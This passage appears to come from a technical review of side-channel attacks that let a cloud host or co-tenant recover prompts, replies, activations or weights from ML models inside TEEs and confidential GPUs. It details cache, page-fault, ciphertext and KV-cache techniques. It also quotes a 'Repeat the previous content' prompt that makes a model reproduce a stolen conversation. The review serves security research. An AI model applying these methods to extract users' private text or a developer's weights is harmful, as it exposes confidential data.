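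Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, monitored one address in every row of the table. They recovered replies with an average character similarity of 94.8%, and prompts with 82.7%. Prompts were harder because the server processes all their tokens together, so the attacker sees which tokens occur but not their order. The team trained a language model to restore the order, using the recovered reply as a guide. This worked well for short questions, but similarity fell to between 32% and 35% for prompts of around 200 tokens.

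Gao and colleagues also report that the recovered prompts averaged 98% similarity in meaning to the originals, on a score computed by another language model. This overstates what the cache revealed about the prompt, because most of the topic can be inferred from the reply alone. In a separate test, they withheld the cache data on the prompt and had their model guess the prompt from the reply. The meaning score fell only from 96.9% to 91.5%, but character similarity fell from 76.2% to 55.2%, so the cache data helped more with the prompt's wording than with its topic.

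The attack in *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) could monitor far fewer tokens. Its spy program checked the rows one at a time, and when there were too many, the processor had often removed a row from the cache before the program checked it again. Monitoring about 200 tokens worked best. By monitoring common English words, the attack recovered about 40% of the tokens in a reply. It recovered a larger share of API keys, the random strings that programs use as passwords, because the test keys contained only digits, the letters a to f and hyphens, and so drew on a smaller set of tokens. A single observation recovered 80% to 90% of a key. With 200 tokens monitored, the spy program had to observe 18 exchanges containing the key to recover all of it.

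| Attack | Attacker | What the attacker watches | Text recovered | Shown in a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hornetz and colleagues | Host | Tokeniser's hash table | Prompts | Yes, Intel TDX |
| Weiss and colleagues | Program on the same core | Table that turns tokens into text | Replies | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Program on the same machine | Embedding table | Prompts and replies | No |
| Adiletta and Sunar | Program on the same machine | Embedding table | Parts of replies | No |

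The leak also exists in a TEE, because encryption does not change which row the program reads. But a confidential VM keeps its decrypted weights in private memory, so neither a spy program nor the host can observe the reads by mapping the same pages. The host would have to use page faults or a cache probe such as Load+Probe instead.

The host would have some advantages over the spy programs. When a row fills exactly one page, as in the earlier example of a small model, the page number alone identifies the token. The host can also stop the guest at each access, so it doesn't have to check a list of rows quickly before the cache changes. If the guest runs on a single virtual core, the host might also see the prompt's tokens in order, which Gao and colleagues could not. However, with one page per token, the host would have to locate 128,256 pages instead of the tokeniser's 2,175, unless the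 guest keeps the table in one continuous block of memory.

All of this is inferred from how the attacks work. According to an abstract on Google Research's website, the TDXRay attack monitored "tokenization and embedding lookups", but the experiments in the published paper cover only tokenisation. An attack on the embedding table also works only if the lookup runs on the CPU. Gao and colleagues attacked ten programs that run language models, and all ten leaked when the model ran on the CPU. With a GPU, nine still leaked because they left the embedding lookup on the CPU. The tenth, Hugging Face's Transformers, did the lookup on the GPU, where the attacker could not observe it.

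## Can the operator infer a model's activations?

With an ordinary dense model, the operator learns almost nothing about the activations from page faults or cache timing, because the program reads the same weights in the same order whatever the input. This changes when a server saves time by skipping weights that the current token doesn't need. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacked such a server in an Intel TDX guest and recovered almost all the text of the prompts and replies.

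### Why skipping weights creates a leak

A layer of a dense model multiplies activations by weights and adds the results. With activations 3 and 5 and weights 2 and 4, the program computes 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. With activations 0 and 7, it computes 0 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 28. It reads the weights in the same order both times, so the operator sees no difference. Yuan and colleagues describe neural networks as constant-time programs for this reason. The tokeniser and the embedding lookup are exceptions, but they come before the layers.

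In the second sum, multiplying by 0 was wasted work. Large models do a lot of such work in their *feed-forward networks*, which are a part of every layer. A feed-forward network first expands the layer's list of activations into a longer one. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, for example, the list grows from 4,096 entries to 11,008. Each entry in the longer list belongs to a *neuron*. An activation function then adjusts the entries, and a common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Finally, a second multiplication, the down projection, shrinks the list again:

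*y* = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ

Here, *a*₁ is the first neuron's value and *w*₁ is its list of weights. If *a*₁ is zero, the first term adds nothing and the program can skip *w*₁. Suppose four neurons have the values 0, 2.1, 0 and 0.4. The program reads only *w*₂ and *w*₄, so a host that tracks which memory pages are read can record 0, 1, 0, 1. This pattern shows which neurons were active, but not how strongly.

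Skipping inactive neurons can save a lot of computation. In the ReLU-type models that Jo and colleagues profiled, the average neuron was active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens, depending on the model, and they cite earlier work in which skipping made models run up to twice as fast. The page size doesn't hide individual neurons, because one neuron's list in Llama 2 has 4,096 two-byte weights and fills two whole pages.

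### Watching a hundred neurons

Jo and colleagues attacked PowerInfer, a model server that builds on llama.cpp and skips inactive neurons. The server ran on the CPU in a TDX guest with 16 virtual cores. The attacker was the host, which had a copy of the model's weights but no account on the service.

The host first has to find the neurons in the guest's memory. With TDXRay, this took thousands of prompts. Jo and colleagues used the disk instead, since the host can see which part of the model file the guest is reading. When the guest then starts copying the data from shared memory into private memory, the host blocks the 16,000 private pages where new data is most likely to go, and the next page fault reveals the destination. Encrypting the disk does not prevent this if the model file keeps its usual layout.

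The host also has to know which token each access belongs to, and it has to block each neuron's page again before the next token. Single-stepping would find the right moment, but it is slow on TDX, so the host instead watches two pages of code that the program uses once per token, one to clear a buffer and one to compute the down projection. Faults on these pages mark the boundary between tokens, so the host knows when to block the neuron pages again.

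These faults also synchronise the 16 cores. Each core handles a share of the neurons, and none can go on to the next prompt token until all have finished the current one, so the host can combine their records. This set-up is more realistic than the published test of TDXRay, which used a single virtual core. However, Jo and colleagues assumed that each user has a separate virtual machine, and overlapping requests from different users would be harder to tell apart.

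Watching every neuron in the first layer slowed the server by 33% to 114%, which users might notice, so the team watched at most 100 of them. This reduced the slowdown to between 3.7% and 7.2%. They chose the first layer because its activations depend most directly on the current token. To select the neurons, they ran the model on about 135,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They started with the neuron whose activity was hardest to predict, then repeatedly added the one that contributed the most new information.

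### Turning yes-or-no observations into tokens

The host now has up to 100 yes-or-no observations for each token. The attacker can work out the text later, on another machine, using their own copy of the model. They recover one token at a time. For each one, they use the model to rank the whole vocabulary from most to least likely to come next. Then they go down the ranking, compute which of the watched neurons each candidate would activate, and stop at the first candidate that matches the host's record.

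For example, suppose the text so far is "The patient has a broken", and the host watched four neurons and recorded 0110. The model ranks "arm" first, but "arm" would produce 1100. The second candidate, "leg", produces 0110, so the host accepts it. The word "tax" might also produce 0110, but it ranks so low that the search never reaches it. The first token of a prompt has no context, so the host has to treat all tokens as equally likely for that position.

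Jo and colleagues tested five open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion weights, on prompts from five datasets that included airline reviews, medical questions and court cases. They scored the recovered text with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences two texts share and gives 1 for a perfect match. Watching 100 neurons gave scores above 0.95 for both prompts and replies, across all models and datasets.

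With fewer neurons, the errors can be hard to spot because the search favors likely words. In one example with 40 neurons, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001", which looks just as plausible. In another with 30, "November" became "September" in the prompt, and the only clue to the mistake was that "November" still appeared in the reply. The rest of both texts came out correctly.

### How many neurons are enough?

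Fifteen yes-or-no observations can form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns, just enough to give each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens its own. This works only if every neuron is active half the time and independently of the others. A neuron that is active for a fraction *p* of tokens provides

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. For *p* = 0.5, this is exactly 1 bit. For *p* = 0.05, it is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits, because the observer could nearly always guess that the neuron is inactive. Dividing 15 by the unrounded figure of 0.2864 gives 52.4, so at least 53 independent neurons of this kind are necessary to tell equally likely tokens apart.

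Real neurons partly duplicate each other, which raises the number needed. The ranking lowers it, because ordinary text is predictable and the neurons only have to supply the information that the context doesn't. The results are consistent with this explanation. OPT-6.7b, the model with the fewest active neurons, needed 80 or more for near-perfect recovery, while the others needed about 30. With 100 randomly chosen OPT neurons, the BLEU score stayed below 0.1.

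Llama 2 and Google's Gemma do not use ReLU, so their activations are rarely zero and a server would normally have almost nothing to skip. Jo and colleagues set the smaller half of the activations in each layer to zero, a method from earlier work on efficiency. Each neuron was then active about half the time and provided almost a full bit of information. The high scores for these two models therefore apply to servers that prune this way, and an operator could not expect them from the models as released.

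The attack also depends on where the computation takes place. Some servers run the frequently active neurons on a GPU and leave the others to the CPU. To test this case, the team let the attacker see only the less active half of each layer:

| Model | Why activations are zero | Tokens in the vocabulary | BLEU when only the less active half is visible |
|---|---|---:|---|
| OPT-6.7b | ReLU | 50,272 | 0.03 with 400 neurons |
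| Nemotron-3-8B | Variant of ReLU | 256,000 | 0.90 with 400 neurons |
| ReluLLaMA-7B | ReLU, added after training | 32,000 | 1.00 with 50 neurons |
| Llama-2-7b | Artificial pruning | 32,000 | 1.00 with 50 neurons |
| Gemma-7b | Artificial pruning | 256,000 | 1.00 with 50 neurons |

The failure on OPT is what the formula predicts for neurons that are rarely active. A neuron active for one token in a thousand provides about 0.011 bits, so 400 such neurons provide at most 4.6 bits in total, far too little to identify a token.

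The attacker also needs the model's weights, to rank the candidates and compute their activations. A developer who customises a public model can keep the changes secret, but small changes give little protection. Jo and colleagues tested this with a private *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model to a task. With 200 watched neurons, four of the five models still scored at least 0.98, and the fifth, OPT, scored 0.91 with 400. They trained the adapter only briefly and on only one part of each layer, so heavier retraining might protect the model better.

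If the weights are public, an operator who recovers the text can compute the activations by running that text through their own copy of the model. The tokeniser attack would therefore expose the activations too, even on a dense server. Jo and colleagues assume that the developer has already closed the leak from the embedding table, and their attack matters most for services whose earlier steps no longer leak.

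### Activations that repeat in encrypted memory

A server running a dense model reads the same weights for every input, but the activations it writes depend on the input. On AMD processors without ciphertext hiding, the hypervisor can see when a stored value repeats. ReLU makes repetition common because it turns every negative number into zero.

CipherSteal, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, uses these repetitions to recover images and videos submitted to a neural network. The attacker is the host, which records only whether each write changed the ciphertext. Recovering an input from this record is much less direct than recovering a cryptographic key, where one entry can correspond to one bit. A single activation may summarise a region of an image, and each pixel in that region can have 256 values.

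The attack therefore has two stages. A first program, trained on examples, turns the record into a partial image. A second program fills in the missing parts based on what images of that kind usually look like. To collect the examples, the attacker sends their own images to the network and records the writes. They do not need to know the network's structure or weights, so this attack requires much less knowledge than SparSEEty.

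Yuan and colleagues tested 13 networks in more than 100 configurations, and the success rate was above 90% in about half of the configurations. They count a recovery as successful if the content looks the same, even if some pixels differ. Such a recovery is enough to violate someone's privacy, but in a medical scan the second stage could add a plausible detail that was not in the original. The team also recovered images during training and used them to train a copy that agreed with the original network more than 98% of the time.

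A real host sees writes from the whole virtual machine and has to pick out those that belong to the network, a difficult step that the experiments leave out. *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that CipherSteal assumed the host could do this, for instance through a tool that monitors the program from inside, and did not include a complete attack.

Their own method doesn't need to follow each write. The hypervisor moves many of the guest's pages to the same physical address, one after another, and counts the ciphertexts that appear there. Zeros are by far the most common content of memory, so the most frequent ciphertext almost certainly stands for zeros. The hypervisor can then move a page of activations to that address and see which 16-byte blocks contain only zeros. This leak doesn't require a server that skips weights, because the program stores the zeros in memory.

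Yan and colleagues tested what this reveals about prompts that ask a 13-billion-weight model for the coordinates of a named place. Each layer has 13,824 neurons. With four values to a block, the hypervisor gets 3,456 yes-or-no observations per layer for each token. From one layer's observations of the last token, a simple statistical model predicted the place's latitude and longitude well enough to identify the continent in most cases. Its R² was 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. An earlier study reached 0.90 using complete activations from an unmodified model.

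The assumed attacker was again the host, but in this experiment the team simulated its view by taking the activations directly from the server and reducing them to what a hypervisor would see. They did carry out the page-moving attack on other software, including a library for three-dimensional medical images. According to their paper, the hypervisors at Amazon, Microsoft and Google could all read the ciphertext of SEV-SNP guests at the time.

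### Reading the stored results of earlier tokens

A language model stores two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*, for every token at every layer, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. This store, the *KV cache*, can reach tens or hundreds of gigabytes on a busy server. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) argues that fast services move the cache out of the TEE into ordinary memory or storage, unencrypted, because protecting it would take too long. The paper's attacker is the company running the service, which has the host's access to that memory and knows the model's weights.

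No side channel is necessary here, because the operator can simply read the numbers. The remaining question is whether numbers from inside the model give away the text. In the first layer, the answer can be a matter of algebra. The model computes a token's key *k* from its embedding *x* by multiplying by a matrix *W*, and then applies a rotation that depends on the token's position. An attacker who undoes the rotation can compute

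*x* = *k* *W*⁻¹

and look up which token has that embedding. This recovered practically all the text from LLaMA-7B, an older model, but it requires a matrix that can be inverted. Many newer models store shorter keys to save memory, and the method failed on most of them. It also failed on deeper layers, where *x* is no longer the embedding of a single token.

Luo and colleagues' second attack, the collision attack, avoids the inversion. The attacker runs candidate tokens through their own copy of the model and compares the resulting keys with the stolen ones. The right token gives a much closer match than the others, so the attacker can stop as soon as one candidate stands out. As in SparSEEty, testing the likely tokens first saves time. The team tested the attack on 1,000 real conversations and scored how similar the recovered text was to the original, with 1 meaning the same text. The basic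 version scored between 0.45 and 0.92, depending on the model and the layer. A version calibrated with known inputs scored at least 0.98 at every layer tested, provided the attacker had the exact weights.

Results were uneven when the attacker lacked the exact weights. When the public Llama 3.1 weights were used to attack a retrained version of the model, the calibrated attack scored 0.89 on the first layer but only 0.26 on a middle one. An attack on LLaMA-2-7B using the weights of LLaMA-7B, which Meta trained separately, recovered nothing useful.

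The third attack loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". The model then often outputs the gist of the conversation, with an average similarity of 0.58.

Complete activations from deep inside a model can also reveal long texts. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that an attacker recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama 3. The setting was a model whose layers are split among several parties, so the attacker was a participant who could read the activations rather than a host outside a TEE.

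Ordinary customers can also attack a KV cache if the server shares it between users. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how a customer sends a guess at someone else's prompt and measures the response time. A fast response suggests that the server had already stored results for the same words. The customer needs no control over the machine but has to guess the text. An operator who has the cache can test one token at a time against the stored numbers.

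### Which experts a token uses

*Mixture-of-experts* models skip some of their weights by design, on any server. For each token, a router uses the activations to choose a few blocks of weights, called *experts*, so a list of the chosen experts is another partial record of the activations.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) measured how much text a list of expert selections reveals. It used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers, each of which picks 4 of 32 experts for every token. There are 35,960 possible combinations, so one layer's choice provides at most 15.1 bits, which is not quite enough to distinguish the model's 201,088 tokens (17.6 bits). All 24 layers together could provide up to 363 bits, but the real figure is lower because the router prefers some combinations and the layers' choices partly repeat each other.

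A small neural network trained to recover each token from that token's list of experts alone got 63.1% of them right. A larger one that considered 32 tokens together reached 91.2%. The larger network was trained on 100 million tokens of text, with expert lists from the same model, and used all 24 layers. It was not tested with only some of the layers or on a different model.

Nuriyev and Kulp mention a malicious host as one possible attacker, but they took the lists directly from the model. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) captured them from outside the model. Their attacker was another program or customer on the same machine, and the server did not run in a TEE. On the CPU, the attacking program shares the memory that holds the experts. It has the operating system move one page of each expert to disk, waits while the model produces a token, and then times how long each page takes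 to read. A fast read means the page is already back in memory because the model used that expert.

The attacker learns more when the model is writing a reply than when it is reading the prompt. During a reply, the model handles one token at a time, so the attacker gets a separate list of experts for each token. For a prompt, the server sorts all the tokens by expert and runs each expert once, so the attacker learns only how many tokens each expert received. Ding and colleagues report that they recovered 92.8% of the tokens in replies. From prompts, they inferred details such as a patient's illness with 99.8% success, but only by choosing from a prepared list of 116 illnesses. The 91.2% result from Nuriyev and Kulp requires a list of experts for each token, which an attacker would not get from a prompt on a server that sorts tokens this way.

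Another user of the same model can also exploit the router. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), the attacker's requests share a batch with the victim's and fill an expert's queue, so the model drops some of the victim's tokens. The effect on the attacker's output shows whether the attacker guessed the victim's next token correctly.

The host of a confidential VM could probably get the same lists from page faults if the experts run on the CPU, although it could not share the experts' memory as Ding and colleagues' program did. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the models they attacked, each expert has 8.65 million weights, which fill more than 4,000 pages at two bytes per weight. The host could detect when the model runs an expert by blocking any one page that the expert always uses. The model has 64 experts in each of 26 layers, so the host would need to watch 1,664 pages,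 about a tenth of the number that SparSEEty blocks at once to locate a neuron.

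## Can the operator extract the model's weights?

The published evidence suggests that the operator can extract the weights only in part. Researchers have used side channels to work out the design of neural networks, to build working imitations of them, and to recover the first-layer weights of small networks almost exactly. *TrEEStealer* describes how to extract complete decision trees from TEEs, but these are far simpler than neural networks. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* cites attacks that recover complete neural networks from a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, but the attacker must measure these on the chip or close to it.

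Weights are harder to extract than prompts because the address of a weight does not reveal its value, whereas the address of a vocabulary node reveals the text. To learn a weight's value, the operator has to find a step in the program that behaves differently depending on that value.

### What a thief could take

A model's *architecture* is the number, types and sizes of its layers. Someone who knows the architecture still has to train the model. A *functional imitation* is a different set of weights that does the same job, perhaps less well. Exact weights are the most valuable, because anyone who has all of them can run the model just as its developer does. A thief with only some of them could keep those fixed and train the rest on the original model's answers, although this is so far only a proposal.

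*DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares its own attack, which recovers architectures, with seven earlier attacks on neural networks. Five of the seven also recover architectures. Of the other two, *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) produces imitations of the model, and the other uses power measurements to recover weights from networks with ReLU. The table sorts these attacks by what the attacker obtains, and adds *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* and *TrEEStealer*.

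| Attack | What it recovers | What the attacker measures | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRecon, Cache Telepathy, DeepCache, GANRED | Architecture | Cache use | None |
| DeepTheft | Architecture | Power consumption | None |
| *DNN Latency Sequencing* | Architecture | Duration of each instruction | Intel SGX |
| *HyperTheft* | Functional imitation | Repeated ciphertext | AMD SEV |
| Power attack on ReLU networks | Weights | Power consumption | Intel SGX |
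| *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* | First-layer weights | Instruction counts | Intel SGX |
| *TrEEStealer* | Complete decision trees | Branches taken | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Park and colleagues doubt that the older attacks would work as well against an enclave. DeepRecon, for example, depends on Flush+Reload, which does not work on an enclave's private memory. Intel has also made power readings less precise on machines where SGX is switched on.

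### Recovering the architecture

Park and colleagues single-step an SGX enclave and time each instruction, a measurement that Nemesis introduced. A single timing reveals little because many instructions take about the same time, so they look for patterns in long series of timings.

A neural network, trained on the attacker's own recordings, first labels each duration with the library function that was probably running. Each type of layer calls its own sequence of functions, so the sequence identifies the layer type. A statistical model then divides each function into short blocks of code and counts how often each block runs. In Darknet, one of the attacked libraries, a function that adds a constant to each output loops once per output. If the blocks run in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, block 3 has run three times, so the layer has three outputs.

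The team trained the attack on 300 randomly generated networks and tested it on 100 others, averaging 50 runs of each. The attack always found the right number of layers. On average, it recovered 97.3% of the architecture's details in Darknet, 96.4% in TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% in ONNX Runtime. It was least reliable on the settings of pooling layers, which shrink an image between other layers. In TensorFlow Lite, it got the window size of one common type right only 58% of the time.

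The attacker must know which library and version the enclave uses, and must be able to start the model repeatedly. Park and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the size of the input images.

A stolen architecture can help with other attacks. The team used the recovered architecture of a small image classifier to train their own copy, then altered images until the copy misclassified them. These images fooled the original classifier 57.8% of the time. Images prepared using any of four well-known architectures instead fooled it at most 34% of the time.

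The tests covered ten types of layer, but not the attention layers that language models use. An operator may not need such fine measurements for a dense language model, because the fixed reading order that protects the prompt also exposes the sizes of the matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 two-byte weights fills 22,016 pages, which a host could count by watching the page faults. But many developers adapt public models, whose architectures are already known.

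### Building an imitation from ciphertext

Training the same network twice produces different weights that can work equally well. Yuan and colleagues trained 40,000 small networks on one simple task and found that the good sets of weights were scattered widely, with useless ones in between. They therefore looked for any set of weights that does the same job, rather than trying to recover the original.

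Like CipherSteal, HyperTheft uses a record of which memory writes left the ciphertext unchanged. These writes store activations, not weights, but the activations depend on the weights. The attacker feeds the record to a *hypernetwork*, a neural network that outputs weights for another network.

To train the hypernetwork, the attacker needs data of the same general type as the victim's, such as photographs or chest X-rays, but the classes can be different. If the victim's model distinguishes cats from dogs, for example, the attacker can collect photographs of eight other things and train a small network to separate each of the 28 possible pairs. The attacker records which writes repeat as each network runs, and the hypernetwork learns to turn each record into weights that can do the same task as the network that produced it. Given a record from the victim, it should then produce weights that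 separate cats from dogs.

One run of the victim is enough for two classes. For ten classes, the attacker needs at least ten runs, one per class, and builds ten yes-or-no models. The attacker sends no queries and can wait for other people to send them.

These are the results for ResNet, a common type of image network:

| Task | Victim's accuracy | Imitation's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits, two classes | 94–98% | 84–91% |
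| Chest X-rays, two classes | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10), two classes | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| Photographs (ImageNet), ten classes | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| The same, with a deeper imitation | 90–95% | 76–83% |
| The same, with 21 simple imitations voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

Guessing gives 50% with two classes, so 78% is a modest success. The abstract's range of 77% to 97% leaves out the weakest ten-class result. The 97% comes from a vision transformer, a larger type of image network. Only its attention layers were inside the TEE, and the rest of its trained weights were public, which probably made the task easier.

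Yuan and colleagues also simulated the measurements for ResNet. SEV-Step did not work with the firmware the virtual machine needed, so they recorded memory writes with Intel Pin, a tool that observes a program from inside. They report that the two methods gave identical records for the programs both could handle. They used a real ciphertext attack only on the vision transformer.

An attacker can also take an imitation and train it further on the victim model's answers. A copy trained from scratch on those answers needs at least 80% as many queries as the victim had training examples to match the victim's accuracy. Starting from HyperTheft's weights reduced this to about 15%, but this approach requires data from the victim's own classes.

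The experiments covered image classifiers and a network that predicts share prices, but no language models. A language model chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary at every step, so the yes-or-no method would need one imitation per token, or 32,000 for Llama 2. On processors that hide ciphertext from the host, the operator would need physical equipment to capture the record that the attack depends on.

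### Solving for exact weights

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes how to calculate a network's weights from the behaviour of its activation functions. Each neuron passes its activation function the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the *bias*. If the function's code takes different paths for large and small sums, a host that identifies the path learns whether the sum is large or small.

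The main example uses the exponential function from Intel's software kit for SGX. The host single-steps the enclave to count the instructions the function executes. The function returns after 17 instructions when the sum is above about 88.72, because the result is too large for the number format, and after 18 when the sum is below about −103.97, because the result is too small. Values in between take more instructions.

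For a simple case, suppose a neuron has one input *x*, and its activation function changes route when *wx* + *b* crosses 2 and when it crosses −2. The attacker tries different values of *x* and halves the interval each time, until they find that the changes occur at *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −1.5. This gives two equations:

0.5*w* + *b* = 2

−1.5*w* + *b* = −2

Subtracting the second from the first gives 2*w* = 4, so *w* = 2 and *b* = 1.

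The attacker needs at least two different thresholds. If every equation had 2 on the right-hand side, *w* = 0 and *b* = 2 would satisfy them all, whatever the true weight was.

The network under attack predicted insurance costs from 11 inputs, so each neuron had 11 weights and a bias, and the attacker needed 12 equations. For each equation, the attacker set ten inputs to small random numbers and varied the eleventh until the sum crossed a threshold. The first layer had 100 neurons and therefore 1,200 unknown numbers. With 20 steps in each search, this comes to 12 × 100 × 20 = 24,000 runs of the network, plus some to find sensible starting values. The errors shrank as the searches became longer:

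| Steps per search | Average error | Largest error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.84 | 786 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 4.50 |
| 25 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |
| 55 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |

The paper describes the average error at 20 steps as less than 1%, but the largest error means that at least one number was still badly wrong. In the one neuron whose values the paper prints, no weight is larger than 0.29, so an error of 4.5 would completely obscure the original value. More steps reduced the largest error to 0.15 but no further, probably because the computer rounded numbers when solving the equations. Adding three extra equations per neuron reduced the largest error by 28% at 25 steps.

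The effect of such errors depends on their size. Developers often round weights to eight bits without much loss of accuracy, so many small errors may be harmless. Yuan and colleagues cite work in which attackers disabled a network by changing between one and five of its roughly ten million weights. Those attackers picked the most damaging weights, so a few random errors would probably do less harm.

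The attacker needs the instruction counts, the network's architecture and the enclave's code, and must be able to feed in arbitrary numbers. The attack does not need the network's output.

That last condition is hard to meet beyond the first layer, because a deeper layer receives its inputs from the layer before it. The attacker has to work backwards through the recovered weights to find an input that produces the desired values, and for some values no such input exists. For example, the sigmoid activation function only produces numbers between 0 and 1, so the sums in the next layer will not come close to 88.72 unless that layer has large weights or each of its neurons receives very many inputs.

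In a second network, with two inputs and layers of four and eight sigmoid neurons, the attack recovered the first layer accurately. For one neuron in the second layer, it found 35 threshold crossings but still could not solve for the five unknown numbers. Several thresholds come in pairs, one positive and one negative, and the instruction count does not show which of the two was crossed.

The leak also depends on how the library computes the function. In a survey of common libraries, PyTorch's sigmoid had branches that depended on the input, but its ReLU did not. In TensorFlow Lite Micro, the library under attack, ReLU leaked with compiler optimisations off but not with the default settings. Code that processes many numbers at once tends to avoid branches because they slow it down. This gives some accidental protection, which a change of compiler or processor could remove.

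### Extracting a complete decision tree

A decision tree consists of tests such as "is the income above 30,000?", and each result determines which test comes next. Banks use these trees to predict credit risk, and hospitals use them in diagnosis. To copy one, an attacker needs to know each test's input and threshold, and the answer each path leads to.

TrEEStealer records whether each test sent the program left or right. In the paper's example, the tree has two inputs, one between 2 and 7 and the other between −2 and 3. The attacker sends 7 and 3, and the first test goes left. When the attacker changes the first input to 2, the test goes right, so the test must depend on that input. The attacker then tries other values for the first input: 4.5 and 3.25 go left, while 2.625 and 2.938 go right. The threshold is therefore between 2.938 and 3.25, and the attacker records the midpoint, 3.094.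 Each query also passes through tests further down the tree, and the attack uses those results to narrow the thresholds of those tests too.

On AMD SEV-SNP, the host gets the record by single-stepping the guest and reading the performance counters. On SGX, the host uses the processor's branch history, a compressed summary of the last 194 branches taken, which the processor uses to predict the next ones. This history remains after the enclave stops. The host cannot read it directly, but can reconstruct it by running its own branches and counting wrong predictions.

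Stopping the enclave adds 103 entries to the history, which leaves room for 91 from the tree. Each test in the tree takes up nine entries in mlpack, one of the attacked libraries, so the attack on SGX works only for trees up to eleven levels deep.

TrEEStealer tested its search algorithm on ten trees with 17 to 469 nodes. Each stolen tree made the same predictions as the original on all the data tried, after 55 to 20,632 queries. An older attack that uses only the model's answers achieved this for one tree, with 28,088 queries where TrEEStealer needed 4,090. These tests ran the algorithm on its own, not against running enclaves, and the paper demonstrated the measurements separately on both platforms. Six of the ten trees were deeper than eleven levels, so the current SGX version could not have extracted them.

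Exposure again depends on the compiler. None of the OpenCV releases the team tested had the pattern needed for the SGX attack, but one leaked on AMD's processors.

Trees are so exposed because the program compares each secret threshold directly with an input. A neural network does not compare inputs with individual weights, and its activation function takes only a sum that may depend on thousands of them.

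### From 1,200 weights to billions

One feed-forward matrix in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 4,096 × 11,008 weights, or about 45 million. If the activation-function attack worked on this model and still needed 20 queries per weight, that matrix alone would take about 900 million queries. In the paper's sample log, 1,439 runs took 953 seconds. At that rate, 900 million queries would take about 19 years, and single-stepping a large language model would be much slower than single-stepping a network with 111 neurons.

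A better search could lower this number considerably. Each run passes through every neuron in the layer, but the published attack uses the measurements for only one. A single search could not cover all 11,008 neurons, because they cross their thresholds at different inputs. If it could, about 82,000 queries would be enough. A long prompt would still help, because it sends many tokens through the layer in a single run.

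The attacker's limited control over inputs is a more basic obstacle than the number of queries. A language model's user can choose tokens, but not the numbers in their embedding rows, so the attacker cannot move an input gradually towards a threshold. Language models also rescale the values between layers, and according to *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, normalisation of this kind should prevent the fast search. The paper leaves transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to future work.

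None of these four papers reports recovering all the weights of a language model, or even one complete layer. An operator who wants the weights would do better to try to extract the key that decrypts them, for example with Heracles on an AMD processor that exposes ciphertext. With the key and the encrypted file, the operator can recover every weight exactly, however large the model is. Breaking the TEE's isolation would have the same result.

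## What changes when the model runs on a confidential GPU?

When the model runs on a confidential GPU, the host can no longer observe most of the computation. It cannot cause page faults in the GPU's work or read the GPU's protected memory, even in encrypted form. It can still watch the traffic between the GPU and the confidential VM, and it can do everything it could before to the work that stays on the CPU, which usually includes tokenisation.

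NVIDIA introduced its confidential mode with Hopper GPUs (such as the H100 and H200) and continued it with Blackwell (the B100 and B200). Its *Confidential AI Solutions* page also lists the newer Rubin generation. According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the mode works only with a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor. Each VM gets one or more whole GPUs and does not share them with other VMs.

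### How the VM checks and locks the GPU

Before the VM sends anything confidential to the GPU, it must check that the host hasn't given it a fake or modified device. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed this check on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The GPU signs a report of 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or settings. As on AMD's processors, the signing key depends on a secret fused into the chip and on the firmware. A verifier in the VM traces the signature back to NVIDIA through a chain of certificates, checks with an NVIDIA service that none of them has been revoked, and compares the hashes with published reference values. GPU programs can start only after these checks succeed.

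A remote user therefore depends on two attestations, one for the VM and one for the GPU. Intel notes that these come from separate services, and it offers a combined one with NVIDIA. The GPU's verifier runs inside the VM, so a user who has checked the VM's software can also let that software check the GPU.

The NVIDIA driver in the VM and the firmware on the GPU also agree on a secret key, using an exchange that the host can watch without learning the key. A firewall on the GPU then blocks the host from the protected memory and most control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million register positions from the host. They found that 99.78% returned zero but 1,042 still returned values, and they asked NVIDIA what those registers are for.

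Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters and hardware debugging port, and it limits the server's remote-management controller to anonymous health data. This is stricter than AMD's default for confidential VMs. NVIDIA's separate development mode turns the GPU's counters back on for programmers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the production mode also restricts fine-grained timers, so some timing functions return negative durations.

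### Copying data through shared memory

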